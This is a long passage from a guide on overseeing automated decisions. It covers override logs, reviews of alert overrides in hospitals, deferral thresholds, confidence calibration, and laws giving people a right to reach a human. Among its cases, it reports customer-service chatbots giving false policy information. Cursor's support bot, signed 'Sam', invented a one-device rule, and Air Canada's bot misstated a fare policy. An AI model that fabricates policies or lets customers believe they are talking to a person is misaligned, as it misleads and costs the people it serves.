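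Some developers have trained models to predict which warnings doctors will override, so that the software can hide them. Such a model can learn the doctors' habits along with their good judgement. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) cautions that when override rates are high, doctors may be overriding important warnings as well as unimportant ones. At the Alabama hospital, a model that always predicted an override would be right 98.9 percent of the time. If the hospital hid every warning with a predicted override rate above 95 percent, it could lose even the warnings about life-threatening reactions.

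The selective labels problem would also make the mistake hard to discover, since doctors cannot respond to a warning they never see. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes a way to learn from overrides in the care of chronic illness, where the same recommendations recur and doctors can see how patients fare over weeks or months. A hospital that wants to use overrides to filter drug warnings could train the model on cases that pharmacists have reviewed, not just on what doctors clicked. It could also keep showing a random sample of the warnings the model would hide, and never filter the most serious ones.

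## Recording overrides and judging them afterwards

To judge overrides afterwards, an institution needs an override log, which records who overrode which output, when, why and with what result.

### What to write down

In the invented entry below, a system recommends stopping a family's child benefit because the claimant seems to have moved abroad, but the caseworker keeps the payment going.

| Field | Sample entry | Why a reviewer needs it |
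|---|---|---|
| Case, time and employee | Case 48213; 12 March 2026, 10:42; employee K7 | To find the file and group entries without using names |
| Model version | Residence check 3.2; recommends a stop at 80% or above | An update or a new threshold can change the output for the same claimant |
| Inputs | Flight out on 2 December 2025; no return flight; latest wage record 30 November | Somebody may correct or update the file later |
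| Output as shown | "Stop payment. Claimant appears to have left the UK." | The caseworker responded to this wording |
| Confidence shown | 86% | To compare stated confidence with results |
| Staff action | Override; payment continues | To separate overrides from corrected inputs and postponed decisions |
| Reason | Fact the system lacks: January and February payslips from a Belfast employer (document 7) | To check the fact |
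| Time taken | File open for 6 minutes | Very short times may be a sign of habit |
| Approver | None required | To know whose decision it was |
| Later outcome | 18 June 2026: tax records confirm UK work throughout; override correct | To judge the decision on later evidence |

The latest wage record was more than three months old when the system recommended the stop, so other claimants with current UK jobs may be getting the same recommendation. The office can now use this entry to look for them.

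Someone other than K7 should fill in the outcome, on a date the office sets when it creates the entry. Otherwise the office may record outcomes only for the cases that come back as complaints. The EU AI Act will require institutions to keep logs for six months, and that period could also run out before an appeal ends.

The caseworker should have to type very little. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (Xie, Liu and He, 2026) reviewed studies of hospital nurses and found the most credible benefits where digital systems cut duplicate entry, transferred data automatically or fitted the way nurses worked. In the sample entry, K7 only has to choose a reason, add a few words and attach the payslips. Software can fill in everything else except the outcome.

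### Why acceptances need an entry too

If the office logs only overrides, it can't calculate an override rate or find the errors that staff let through. It also can't trace everyone a fault has affected. Once it discovers the old wage records, it needs to recheck the stops that other caseworkers accepted, and it can find those only if it saved the inputs and model version for each one.

An employee who clicks "accept" may not agree with the suggestion or act on it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* followed what primary care doctors did after a prompt about blood pressure in kidney disease. When they accepted a suggested blood test, they signed the order only about a third of the time. In four other cases, a doctor signed for a medicine apparently by mistake, and the patient pointed it out. One patient had noticed that the visit summary listed a drug they had never taken.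 A log that recorded only the click would have counted all of these as agreement.

Doctors could also postpone a prompt until the next visit, which they did for 15 percent of the prompts. They had to give a reason for overriding a prompt but not for postponing it, so some may have postponed to avoid explaining themselves. The office should record postponements separately and note what finally happened to each one.

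### Reasons that explain nothing

Two hospitals in Riyadh required doctors to choose a reason from a menu whenever they overrode a medication alert. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.2 million of these overrides. Doctors chose an option indicating that no reason had been selected for 37.7 percent of them, and "Physician Approved Override", which records only that a physician overrode the alert, for another 43.4 percent. Together with "Physician Clinical Judgement" and "Physician Addressed", these options account for 89 percent of the overrides, and none of the four describes anything about the patient.

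Doctors could also type a reason, but did so for only 0.3 percent of overrides. Of those entries, 68 percent were nonsense, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh", so about one override in a thousand had a meaningful comment.

More specific menus seem to produce more specific answers. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors gave no reason for 13 percent of overrides. In 33 percent they said they would monitor the patient, in 27 percent that they would adjust the dose, and in 26 percent that the patient had already tolerated the combination. The hospitals and alerts differed, so the menu may not explain all of the improvement. A specific reason can also be untrue, as Slight and colleagues found when they checked whether doctors had done the monitoring they promised. But a reviewer can at least check a stated plan to monitor the patient,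 unlike a reason such as "clinical judgement".

Alsaidan and colleagues recommend removing the option to give no reason and tailoring the menu of reasons to each type of alert. Hurried staff who can no longer skip the reason may just pick the next easiest choice, such as "other". Slight and colleagues found that doctors chose "other" for 98 of 496 overrides and explained themselves in only 18.

Staff also have little reason to write well if nobody reads what they write. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found that some override reasons referred the matter to another person, although other users often cannot see them. Each reason in the menu should therefore go to someone who can act on it. A benefits office could use the grounds for an override set out earlier:

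| Reason | What the employee adds | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or outdated input | The correct value | The team that maintains the data |
| Legal exception | The rule that applies | The team that sets the system's rules |
| Fact the system lacks | The fact and where to find it | The developers, who may be able to add it |
| Unusual case | What is unusual | The developers |
| Something seems wrong, but I can't say what | Nothing | A colleague, who rereads the file |
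| Policy too strict or too lenient | The policy | The managers responsible for it |

The fifth option lets staff report a hunch honestly. Without it, a caseworker with a hunch must either accept an output she distrusts or invent a fact to justify overriding it.

### Angry comments that led to broken alerts

A student researcher at Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, noticed that some doctors' override comments sounded furious. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues then checked whether the anger was justified and reported the results in *Cranky comments*. Of the 282 alert rules that had fired in under two years, 120 had at least ten comments. The researchers read up to 50 comments for each of those rules and compared them with the patients' records and the rule's logic. They classed 62 rules as broken and another 13 as needing improvement.

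One alert recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, for patients already taking one called carvedilol, because the drug database listed carvedilol in a separate class that the rule did not include. One user wrote "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" and another wrote "You are stupid." Another alert called for blood tests for patients on cyclosporine, including those who used it only as eye drops and did not need the tests.

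A third alert warned of low or missing potassium in patients whose potassium was normal. It fired whenever the laboratory entered a word, such as "hemolyzed", in place of a number. After the hospital group corrected the rule, the alert appeared 474 times a week, down from 977.

The researchers counted a rule as broken if it misfired even once in the cases they checked, so many of the 62 may have worked most of the time. But they didn't investigate the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments, and some of those rules may also have been faulty.

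Aaron and colleagues also tested ways to decide which rules to check first. A random choice of 20 rules would have included about 12 faulty ones.

| How the researchers ranked the rules | Faulty rules among the top 20 |
|---|---|
| How often users left a comment | 8 |
| Share of comments containing words or punctuation that suggested frustration | 16 |
| Share of comments flagged by a simple machine learning model | 17 |

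The content of staff comments was therefore a better guide to faulty rules than the number of comments. Partners dropped the model, which had needed people to label a set of comments first and found only one more faulty rule than the word list. The 120 rules had received about 55 comments a day, averaging 25 characters, so the team responsible for the alerts now gets all the comments in a daily email with the angry ones highlighted.

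Comments can also show that an alert is correct but badly timed. The blood pressure prompt appeared as soon as a doctor opened the patient's record, and the doctor had to answer it before continuing. One doctor asked for the removal of an alert "THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT".

### When the alert works but the hospital has changed

Many users leave no comments, so a hospital also needs to look for faults in its alert data. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for doing this, developed at the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group with about 1,500 alerts that interrupted staff.

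1. Screen. They listed the alerts and collected six months of hospital cases in which staff took no action on one. They left out warnings about drug interactions and allergies.
2. Identify. They ranked the alerts by how often staff overrode them and looked for any whose daily frequency had at least doubled or halved. They also broke the figures down by hospital, type of staff and department. A panel of more than thirty specialists reviewed the top alerts in one session, and smaller groups investigated any alert the panel couldn't explain.
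3. Correct. They ranked the problems by priority, compared possible fixes and recommended who should be responsible for each alert.

Eleven of the 1,500 alerts produced nearly half of all overrides. The number of overrides was stable throughout for eight of them but rose sharply for the other three. One of those three appeared when a patient's isolation precautions did not match the patient's infection. Its overrides jumped in April 2023, mostly at one site, and made up almost a tenth of the total.

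Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic, so examining the software alone would not have revealed the problem. The hospital group had ended universal masking for COVID-19 around that time and changed its rules on protecting patients. Nurses at the site, many of them new, also thought checking isolation precautions was the infection control team's job. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended showing the alert only to that team.

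The Mayo and Partners methods find different faults. Angry comments can expose an alert that has been wrong since its first day, even though it may never show a sudden rise in overrides. A sudden rise can reveal a problem that nobody has written about. Both methods depend on staff objecting, so neither will find a faulty output that everyone accepts.

### From entries to a verdict

A benefits office can analyse its log in four steps.

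#### 1. Compare override rates

The office should calculate the override rate for each reason, employee, site and group of claimants. Comparing groups matters because a claimant sees only her own case. The Federation of American Scientists' *FairCare Verification* (2026), a memo on AI in Medicaid, points out that harm from algorithms often appears as a statistical pattern that no single patient could easily detect or prove. If staff override 4 percent of stops overall but 12 percent of those for self-employed claimants, the system may be misreading irregular income, or staff may be more lenient towards self-employed people. The office cannot determine which explanation is right from the rates alone.

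Differences between employees' override rates are often just chance. If the office's override rate is 5 percent and each caseworker handles 200 outputs, a typical caseworker will override 10, but anywhere from 4 to 16 would be unremarkable. Caseworkers may also have different kinds of cases, so the office should compare those who do similar work.

#### 2. Review a sample blind

The reviewer should first see the file as it stood at the time, without the system's output or the employee's decision. Otherwise she might defer to the system, as the employee might have done, or to a colleague she respects. After reaching her own answer, she should read the employee's recorded reason and say whether it changes her mind, since the employee may have learned something by phone that isn't in the file.

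Alsaidan and colleagues had two pharmacists independently review 307 overrides. The pharmacists judged 79 percent appropriate overall, but only 43 percent of those for newly recorded drug allergies. They agreed well in a pilot, but the review was not blind, because they knew that a doctor had overridden every alert. The review also left out alerts that doctors had accepted, because the hospitals' reports gave no details of them.

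Reviewing acceptances as well as overrides can change the verdict on how well staff catch the AI's errors. Suppose staff override 60 of 1,000 outputs and accept 940. Reviewers check all 60 overrides and find that 45, or 75 percent, corrected an error. They also check a random sample of 94 acceptances and find five wrong. This suggests about 50 wrong acceptances in total, so staff caught 45 of about 95 errors, or just under half. With a sample this small, the number of wrong acceptances could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 110, so staff may have caught between 30 and 70 percent of the errors. Checking more acceptances would narrow that range.

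#### 3. Compare outcomes where they exist

Because of selective labels, the office will usually learn more about payments that staff kept going than about stops they accepted. It should therefore report the two kinds of decision separately and use planted-error tests to learn more about the accepted stops.

The office learns more from outcomes when it sorts them by the reason for the override, as the Swedish employment study did. If 90 percent of overrides based on a payslip prove right but only 30 percent of those based on an unusual travel pattern do, the office can tell staff to investigate travel patterns further before acting on them.

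#### 4. Decide when to fix or suspend the system

The office should set this rule before a problem arises, when nobody has a decision to defend. The thresholds below are only examples.

| What the office finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| The weekly override rate for one type of output doubles, with at least 20 overrides by three or more employees | Starts a blind review within two working days |
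| Several employees report the same wrong input | Checks the data the same day, whatever the override rate |
| Reviewers trace at least a fifth of the sampled outputs to one fault | Fixes the fault and rechecks every case it touched, including acceptances |
| The fault can stop payments and the office cannot fix it within a day | Suspends that type of output, keeps payments going and has staff decide the cases |

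The minimum of 20 overrides prevents many false alarms. If a type of output normally attracts four overrides a week, chance alone will produce eight or more in about one week in 20. Without the minimum, an office that watched 100 such types would get about five false alarms a week. If 40 is normal, a jump to 80 is almost certainly not chance. A rare type of output may never reach 20, so the office also needs the rule about repeated reports.

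The threshold for suspending a gatekeeper should be lower than for a decision aid, because a gatekeeper's errors take effect while the office investigates. The few overrides in its log may also cover only the cases of people who managed to reach a member of staff.

### When managers use the log against staff

Staff may reasonably fear that managers will use a detailed log to punish disagreement with the AI. Nurses in the call centres of the US health group Kaiser Permanente described something similar in The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026). Pa Vue, a nurse who attends performance meetings as a union representative, said she had seen colleagues get lower scores for following their professional opinion instead of the software's recommendations. Kaiser said its call centre tools support quality assurance and have human oversight.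 It denied using average call time to assess staff but declined to answer questions about how it uses AI to evaluate nurses.

These accounts come from seven current and former nurses during a labour dispute, so they illustrate how monitoring can change behaviour but not how common the practice is. One nurse said she held back from comforting a woman who had just received a terminal cancer diagnosis, because a longer call might lower her monthly score. A caseworker who expects the same treatment for overrides will make fewer of them, or choose whichever reason attracts the least attention. The log would then mislead the managers who rely on it.

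The Right to Override Act, a bill before the U.S. Senate, would ban sharing identifiable data on staff overrides. The ban would also cover data on how often staff follow the AI, so managers couldn't get round it by ranking them on agreement instead. It would also protect groups small enough for someone to identify their members. The bill treats a retaliatory investigation as punishment, so a hospital could break the law by searching through a nurse's overrides because she had disagreed with the AI.

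But the bill restricts sharing the data, not collecting it, and does not define sharing. A hospital could argue that a manager who opens the log herself has shared nothing. If a court disagreed, the hospital might be unable to help someone who repeatedly overrides important warnings. Slight and colleagues found that 37 of the 62 doctors they studied had made at least three inappropriate overrides. A hospital has good reason to want those doctors to know, but when more than half of the group has the same problem, it should also check whether the alerts or the working conditions are a cause.

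An institution can keep most of the log's value without giving managers everyone's record. It can replace names with codes, as in the sample entry, and let only a small review team outside line management match the codes to names. Managers would see override rates for sites and groups of at least ten employees, while each employee would get private feedback on her own decisions. The team would reveal a name only if blind review confirmed a pattern of serious errors that feedback had not corrected, or if there were signs of fraud. Override rates would not affect appraisals or pay. Alsaidan and colleagues also suggest guaranteeing confidentiality to encourage doctors to give accurate reasons.

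The log can end up in court whatever the institution promises internally, but that can help employees as well as harm them. If somebody later accuses K7 of paying an ineligible claimant, her entry shows that she had two recent payslips from a Belfast employer when she decided. She should be able to read the entry and keep a copy.

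## Which cases the system should hand to a person

Staff can't override a decision they never see, so an institution that uses software to screen cases has to settle in advance which ones the software may finish alone and which must reach a person. For example, if the software rejects a job applicant before any recruiter opens her file, the override log has no entry for her.

### People whom no employee sees

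Some law firms use an AI assistant to handle first enquiries. Strydom (2026), in *When AI Screens People Out, It Is Making a Decision*, criticises a vendor for promising that its assistant applies a firm's criteria for accepting clients but does not decide whether anyone has a legal case. Strydom, who advises employers in New Zealand, argues that the assistant makes that decision when it turns a caller away. Employees there have 90 days to raise most grievances with their employer. If a dismissed worker calls on day 80 and the assistant classes her as "not a fit", no lawyer learns of her call, and she may lose her claim ten days later.

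A wrong acceptance is easier to correct than a wrong rejection, because the caller reaches a lawyer who can notice the mistake. The same is true in hiring. If software rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants, a recruiter who carefully reads the other 100 files can remove unsuitable applicants but will not see any suitable ones the software rejected.

Derek Mobley, who is suing the software company Workday, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and that every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 am, less than an hour after he applied, which suggests that no recruiter had read the application, though a recruiter might also have rejected him. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let his age discrimination claim proceed as a collective action. Workday denies discriminating and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

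Customer service chatbots can also misstate a company's policy. In November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. The page it linked to ruled this out. Moffatt bought two flights and applied for the reduced fare within a week. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for what the chatbot said, and awarded him C$650.88 in damages.

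Moffatt did reach an Air Canada employee, who admitted in an email a year before the ruling that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not pay the refund. A transfer to a person helps only if that person can correct the error, within whatever refund limit the company sets.

In April 2025, customers of the coding tool Cursor asked why it kept logging them out. An AI support agent replied that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. No such policy existed, and some customers said they had cancelled before a co-founder corrected the answer. The replies were signed "Sam", so customers could easily have assumed they were already talking to a person.

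Other customers know they are talking to software but cannot reach a person. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) calls this "chatbot purgatory", an endless loop of automated responses, and warns that it is especially harmful when someone needs help with a disputed debt, legal rights or healthcare.

### When a handover raises accuracy

Deferral means the system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it or making a recommendation. The simplest rule is to defer the cases where the system's confidence is lowest.

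Suppose a system is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. It gets 96 percent right among the 800 where its confidence scores are highest and 66 percent right among the other 200. The institution lets the system decide the 800 and gives the 200 to staff, who get 85 percent of them right.

| | Correct if the system decides everything | Correct after the handover |
|---|---|---|
| 800 cases the system is surest of | 768 | 768 (system) |
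| 200 cases it is least sure of | 132 | 170 (staff) |
| Total | 900 (90%) | 938 (93.8%) |

Staff improve the result even though their 85 percent is lower than the system's overall 90 percent, because they only have to beat the system on the cases it hands over. In general,

change in accuracy = share handed over × (staff accuracy on those cases − system accuracy on those cases)

Here that is 0.2 × (0.85 − 0.66), or 3.8 percentage points.

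Now suppose the system's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, so the 200 cases it hands over are no harder for it than the rest. It would have got 90 percent of them right, and staff still get 85 percent. The handover then changes overall accuracy by 0.2 × (0.85 − 0.90), lowering it to 89 percent. Staff might do better on this easier mix of cases, but the handover would help only if they got more than 90 percent right.

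A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it is right in about 80 percent of the cases where it states 80 percent confidence. An institution can test this by grouping past cases by stated confidence and counting the errors in each group.

Good calibration alone does not make a system's confidence useful for choosing which cases to hand to a person. A system that states 90 percent confidence every time and is right 90 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but staff could not use its confidence to tell one case from another. A badly calibrated system can still rank cases correctly. If a system stated 99 percent confidence for 800 easy cases and 90 percent for 200 hard ones, but was right less often than that in both groups, an office that handed over the fifth with the lowest confidence would still choose the 200 hard cases.

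Calibration matters when the office sets a fixed threshold. Since staff get 85 percent of the hard cases right, the office might sensibly have the system defer to them whenever its confidence is below 85 percent. The overconfident system would then hand them no cases, because its confidence is 90 percent on cases it gets right only 66 percent of the time.

The office also needs to know how well staff decide without the system. If neither the system nor the caseworker can detect that a claim rests on a forged document, handing her the claim takes up her time without changing the decision. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, argue that designers should therefore learn from people's mistakes as well as from outcomes. They also let a decision aid defer by giving the manager no recommendation, so she has to decide herself.

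In McLaughlin and Spiess's online experiment, each participant made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with help from one of several algorithms, assigned at random. The most successful algorithm was designed assuming people would follow it only when they were unsure. Participants who used it did better than people without help and better than the best algorithm alone. This is unusual, since a person with an algorithm did best in only 16 of the 53 articles covered by a review that McLaughlin and Spiess cite.

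### Where the confidence figure comes from

A scoring model, such as one that rates claims for fraud, typically gives each case a score between 0 and 1. The score looks like a probability but may not be one. Developers can convert it into a probability by running the model on past cases with known answers. If 60 percent of the claims that scored 0.8 were fraudulent, a score of 0.8 becomes a probability of 0.6. An office could then let the system decide claims with probabilities near 0 or 1 and send those in the middle to a person. The conversion depends on having representative past cases, which selective labels make hard to get, because an office rarely learns whether claims it never investigated were fraudulent.

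Estimating confidence is harder with a language model, which produces text instead of a score. The model assigns a probability to each word it could write next. If the answer is a single word, such as "eligible", developers can use that word's probability as a measure of confidence. But in a long answer, the probabilities also reflect the phrasing, so a correct explanation of a refund rule can have a low probability because there are many ways to word it.

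Developers can instead ask the model to estimate, as a percentage, how likely its answer is to be correct. But the model generates that number in the same way as the rest of its text, so the number may have little to do with accuracy. Developers can also ask the same question ten times and count how often the answers agree. This costs about ten times as much, and if the chatbot's instructions contain an outdated refund rule, all ten answers will probably agree on it.

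Models' stated confidence was a very poor guide to their accuracy on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of expert-level academic questions that Phan and colleagues published in 2025. The models they tested answered fewer than 14 percent of the questions correctly, and their stated confidence typically exceeded their accuracy by more than 70 percentage points. The test exaggerates the problem for everyday work, because its designers selected questions that leading models had got wrong. Models have also improved since then. An institution still shouldn't use stated confidence as a threshold until it has compared that confidence with results on its own cases.

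Language models can get better at recognising when not to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compared two of the company's models on short factual questions.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |
| Answered correctly | 24% | 22% |
| Answered wrongly | 75% | 26% |

The newer model declined about half of the questions, which avoided most of the wrong answers and only slightly reduced the number of correct ones, as a good deferral rule should. But it was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered, so it was not safe to let it decide alone whenever it gave an answer.

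### Asking radiologists to look again

Germany's breast screening programme ran a large test of a system that sorted scans by confidence. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of this study, called PRAIM, which followed 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every scan independently, and each could use AI software from Vara. At least one of them did so for 260,739 women.

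The software divided those women's scans into three groups.

- It tagged 59 percent as normal, and radiologists could see the tag before reading the scan.
- It classed 1.5 percent as highly suspicious but did not reveal this at first. If a radiologist judged one of these scans unsuspicious, a prompt marked the suspicious area and asked her to look again.
- It gave no advice on the rest, so the radiologists decided those unaided.

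The prompt to look again appeared for 2,233 scans. Radiologists accepted it for 1,077 of them (48 percent). As a result, 541 women returned for more tests, and 204 cancers were diagnosed. Radiologists rejected the prompt for the other 1,156 scans. Eisemann and colleagues do not know how many of those rejections were correct, because a missed cancer may not be found for two or three years. Some accepted prompts may also have done little good, because 61 of the 204 cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that might never have caused harm.

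Radiologists also overrode the software's normal tag for 1,905 women, called them back, and found cancer in 20 of them, or about one in 95. Among women called back after a radiologist accepted a prompt, more than one in three had cancer. The software's confidence was therefore informative but not conclusive, both for normal tags and for prompts.

The radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and called back about the same share of women either way. The study did not assign scans at random, so these figures rely on statistical adjustment. Some radiologists used the software for scans tagged as normal and then switched to another program for the rest. Some of the authors are from Vara.

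The researchers then calculated what would have happened if the software had cleared every normal-tagged scan without a radiologist. The software alone would have decided the result for more than half of the women. The detection rate would have been 16.7 percent higher than without the software, compared with 17.6 percent higher when radiologists read every scan. Radiologists would have had far less to read, and 1,885 women without a cancer diagnosis would not have been called back. But the 20 women with cancer would have been told their scans were clear. The screening programme has to decide whether that trade-off is acceptable, because better confidence estimates cannot settle it.

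A radiologist read every scan, but the software's tag may have influenced her. The median reading time was 16 seconds for a scan tagged as normal, 30 seconds for one without advice and 99 seconds for one the software classed as highly suspicious. Sorting scans is meant to save time on the easy ones, but it also leaves less time to notice a cancer that the software missed, and Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag may lead to automation bias. Hiding the prompt until the radiologist had made her own assessment reduced that risk for the suspicious scans.

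### Confident errors, unfamiliar cases and full queues

If the system hands over only the cases where its confidence is low, staff cannot catch the errors it makes with high confidence. In the worked example, 62 decisions are still wrong after the handover, and 32 of them are among the 800 cases that staff never see. Training staff to handle the deferred cases better would not help any of those 32 people.

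Confidence is also less reliable when new cases differ from those the developers used to set the threshold. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google system on 115,973 past mammograms from five UK screening services, where it detected more cancers than the first radiologist to read each scan. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without affecting anyone's care. The new cases differed enough that the threshold needed resetting. A benefits office can run the same kind of silent trial before it lets a system decide anything. The office can also send unfamiliar cases to staff however confident the system is, such as claims involving a new benefit rule or a type of document the system has not handled before.

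Staff can also receive too many cases. Suppose the office in the worked example defers 400 cases instead of 200, and the system would have got 90 percent of the extra 200 right. The system gets 588 of the remaining 600 right.

| Cases deferred | Staff accuracy on them | Total correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 900 |
| 200 | 85% | 938 |
| 400 | 85% | 928 |
| 400 | 75%, because staff have to hurry | 888 |

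Handing the extra cases to staff does harm even if staff keep up, because the system was better at those cases. If staff have to rush, the results are worse than if the system had decided every case alone.

An institution may create this problem by cutting jobs before it knows how much work the system will leave for staff. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts in 2025 after introducing a voice bot for customer calls. The bank reversed the cuts in August, after the staff union said call volumes were rising and it was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones.

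When a queue grows too long, it would be safer to let cases wait than to lower the confidence threshold so that the system decides more of them, as long as waiting does little harm. This is so when a claimant's payments continue during the check. Staff should then start with the cases in which a mistake or a delay would do the most damage, rather than those that arrived first.

### Triggers the system does not control

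If the system alone chooses which cases to hand over, it can keep the ones where it is confident but wrong. Strydom recommends triggers that the system does not control. In the law firm example, callers would go to a person if they mentioned dismissal or a deadline, showed signs of distress, or had their enquiry declined.

Some of these triggers depend more on the system than others. A simple rule can find the word "dismissed" in a message or detect that the assistant is about to decline someone. Recognising distress takes judgement, so if the same language model does it, the model still partly controls which cases go to a person. A benefits office could combine several triggers, since each misses different errors.

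| Reason for sending a case to staff | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Mistakes in cases the system finds hard | Confident errors |
| Unusual or missing data | Mistakes in unfamiliar cases | Mistakes in ordinary-looking cases |
| The person asks | Mistakes she notices | Wrong answers she believes |
| The system is about to refuse | Wrong refusals | Wrong approvals |
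| Random selection | A few errors of every kind | Most errors |

Sending every refusal to staff gives the most protection against wrongful refusals, but it may be impractical for an employer that rejects 900 applicants for each job. Strydom suggests auditing a sample of decisions, weighted towards rejections because nobody else will see those.

Suppose the employer reads a random 90 of the 900 rejected applications and finds six that deserved an interview. That suggests about 60 wrong rejections among the 900, although the true number could plausibly be between about 30 and 120. The employer should interview the six applicants and look for what they have in common. If four of them had a gap in employment, it should recheck every other rejected applicant who had one.

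The recruiter should read the 90 files blind, mixed in with some that the software accepted. The employer could add some applicants who only just missed the cut, because they are more likely to have been wrongly rejected, but it should count them separately. If it checked only near misses, it would never find a good applicant whom the software ranked at the bottom.

### A right to ask for a person

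New laws most often require a handoff to a person when the customer asks for one. Spain's Law 10/2025 (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025) bars providers of basic services, such as electricity and passenger transport, and other large companies from using chatbots or answering machines as their only form of customer service. Customers must be able to ask for a person at any point, and companies must answer 95 percent of those requests within three minutes on average.

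The Spanish law also lets customers who are unhappy with an employee's answer ask for a supervisor or a quality department during the same call, which helps if the employee cannot change the chatbot's decision. If the transfer would take more than three minutes, the company may contact the customer later the same working day. Companies have until 28 December 2026 to comply, according to Cuatrecasas' *Impact of the new Customer Service Act* (2025).

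California's AB 1609 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), prohibits them from presenting a chatbot as a human and requires them to let customers ask for a person during business hours. When a customer asks, the business must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or book a call within one business day, and must try to keep their total wait under an hour. Penalties are up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one, but only public prosecutors can enforce the law.

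In a letter, business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2026) said the spring version of the bill would raise costs, put stress on employees and make service worse. Their concern about staff is reasonable, because an agent with a long queue and a 15-minute deadline may rush the customer she is already helping. The option to book a call eases that pressure. The groups also objected that the bill covered free services, which the enacted law excludes.

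PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that the customer service software suppliers Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are responding by building transfers to staff into their AI products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations a human finishes. This pricing spares companies from paying both Zendesk and an employee for the same conversation. It may also give Zendesk a reason to design its AI to finish as many conversations as it can.

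An EU directive on financial services sold at a distance has applied since 19 June 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023). A summary from the European Parliament explains that consumers dealing with a chatbot or an automated adviser can ask for a person to help them better understand how the contract would affect their finances. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that they must be able to get that help, not merely request it, before they sign.

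Many of the people in the earlier examples would get no help from California's law. It does not apply to public benefits offices, and it exempts hospitals' communications about care, billing and insurers' prior approval of treatment. It also does not require the person who answers to have any authority over the decision, so a customer could reach an agent within ten minutes who cannot change what the chatbot decided.

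## How to show uncertainty to frontline staff

A caseworker must decide how much to rely on each recommendation, and her general impression of the system may not help. In *LLMs in social services* (2026), Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues gave 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food aid. These caseworkers help people apply but do not decide claims. A control group answered without AI help and got 49 percent right. The others saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question, and the researchers varied the share of correct suggestions from 53 to 100 percent.

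On the 35 questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, the control group got 38 percent right. A correct suggestion raised accuracy to 73 percent, while a wrong one lowered it by 18 percentage points. On the easy questions, wrong suggestions cut accuracy from 75 to 30 percent, which means many caseworkers gave up an answer they would have got right alone. Caseworkers also ignored good advice, as those whose chatbot was at least 96 percent accurate averaged only 76 percent. Caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04.

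The suggestions did not show how reliable each one was. A good signal would lead staff to check wrong suggestions more often than right ones.

### What each signal adds

| What the screen shows | What a caseworker can learn from it | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| A category, such as "high risk" | Which way the system leans | Whether the case was close to the boundary |
| A percentage | How strong her own evidence must be | Why the system is unsure |
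| A range, such as 14 to 30 hours of care | How unusual her own figure would be | Which figure suits this person |
| A short list of possible answers | Which alternatives to check | Which answer is right, and how likely each one is |
| A word, such as "unsure" | That the case needs a closer look | How unsure, unless the office has defined the word |
| A notice of missing or unusual inputs | Where to look for a relevant fact | Whether the fact would change the result |
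| A second model's disagreement | That the output depends on how developers built the model | Which model is right |

Staff can apply the override rule most directly when the system shows its confidence as a percentage. If a well-calibrated system is 86 percent confident that a payment should be stopped, the chance that the stop is wrong is 14 percent before the caseworker opens the file. If she then finds the sign from the earlier benefits example, which is 12 times as common among wrong stops as among correct ones, the chance of error rises to 66 percent. Had the system been 99 percent confident, the same sign would raise it to only 11 percent. A category such as "likely moved abroad" could cover both cases, so she would not know whether her evidence was strong enough to override the system. Swedish employment caseworkers had this problem because they saw a recommendation without the score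 behind it.

Staff may find a frequency, such as "86 of 100 similar stops were right", easier to use than a percentage. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) cites a skin cancer screening experiment by Cao and colleagues. In that experiment, showing uncertainty as a frequency helped people adjust their reliance on the AI and made them less likely to favour whatever confirmed their own view.

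### Ranges that nurses misread

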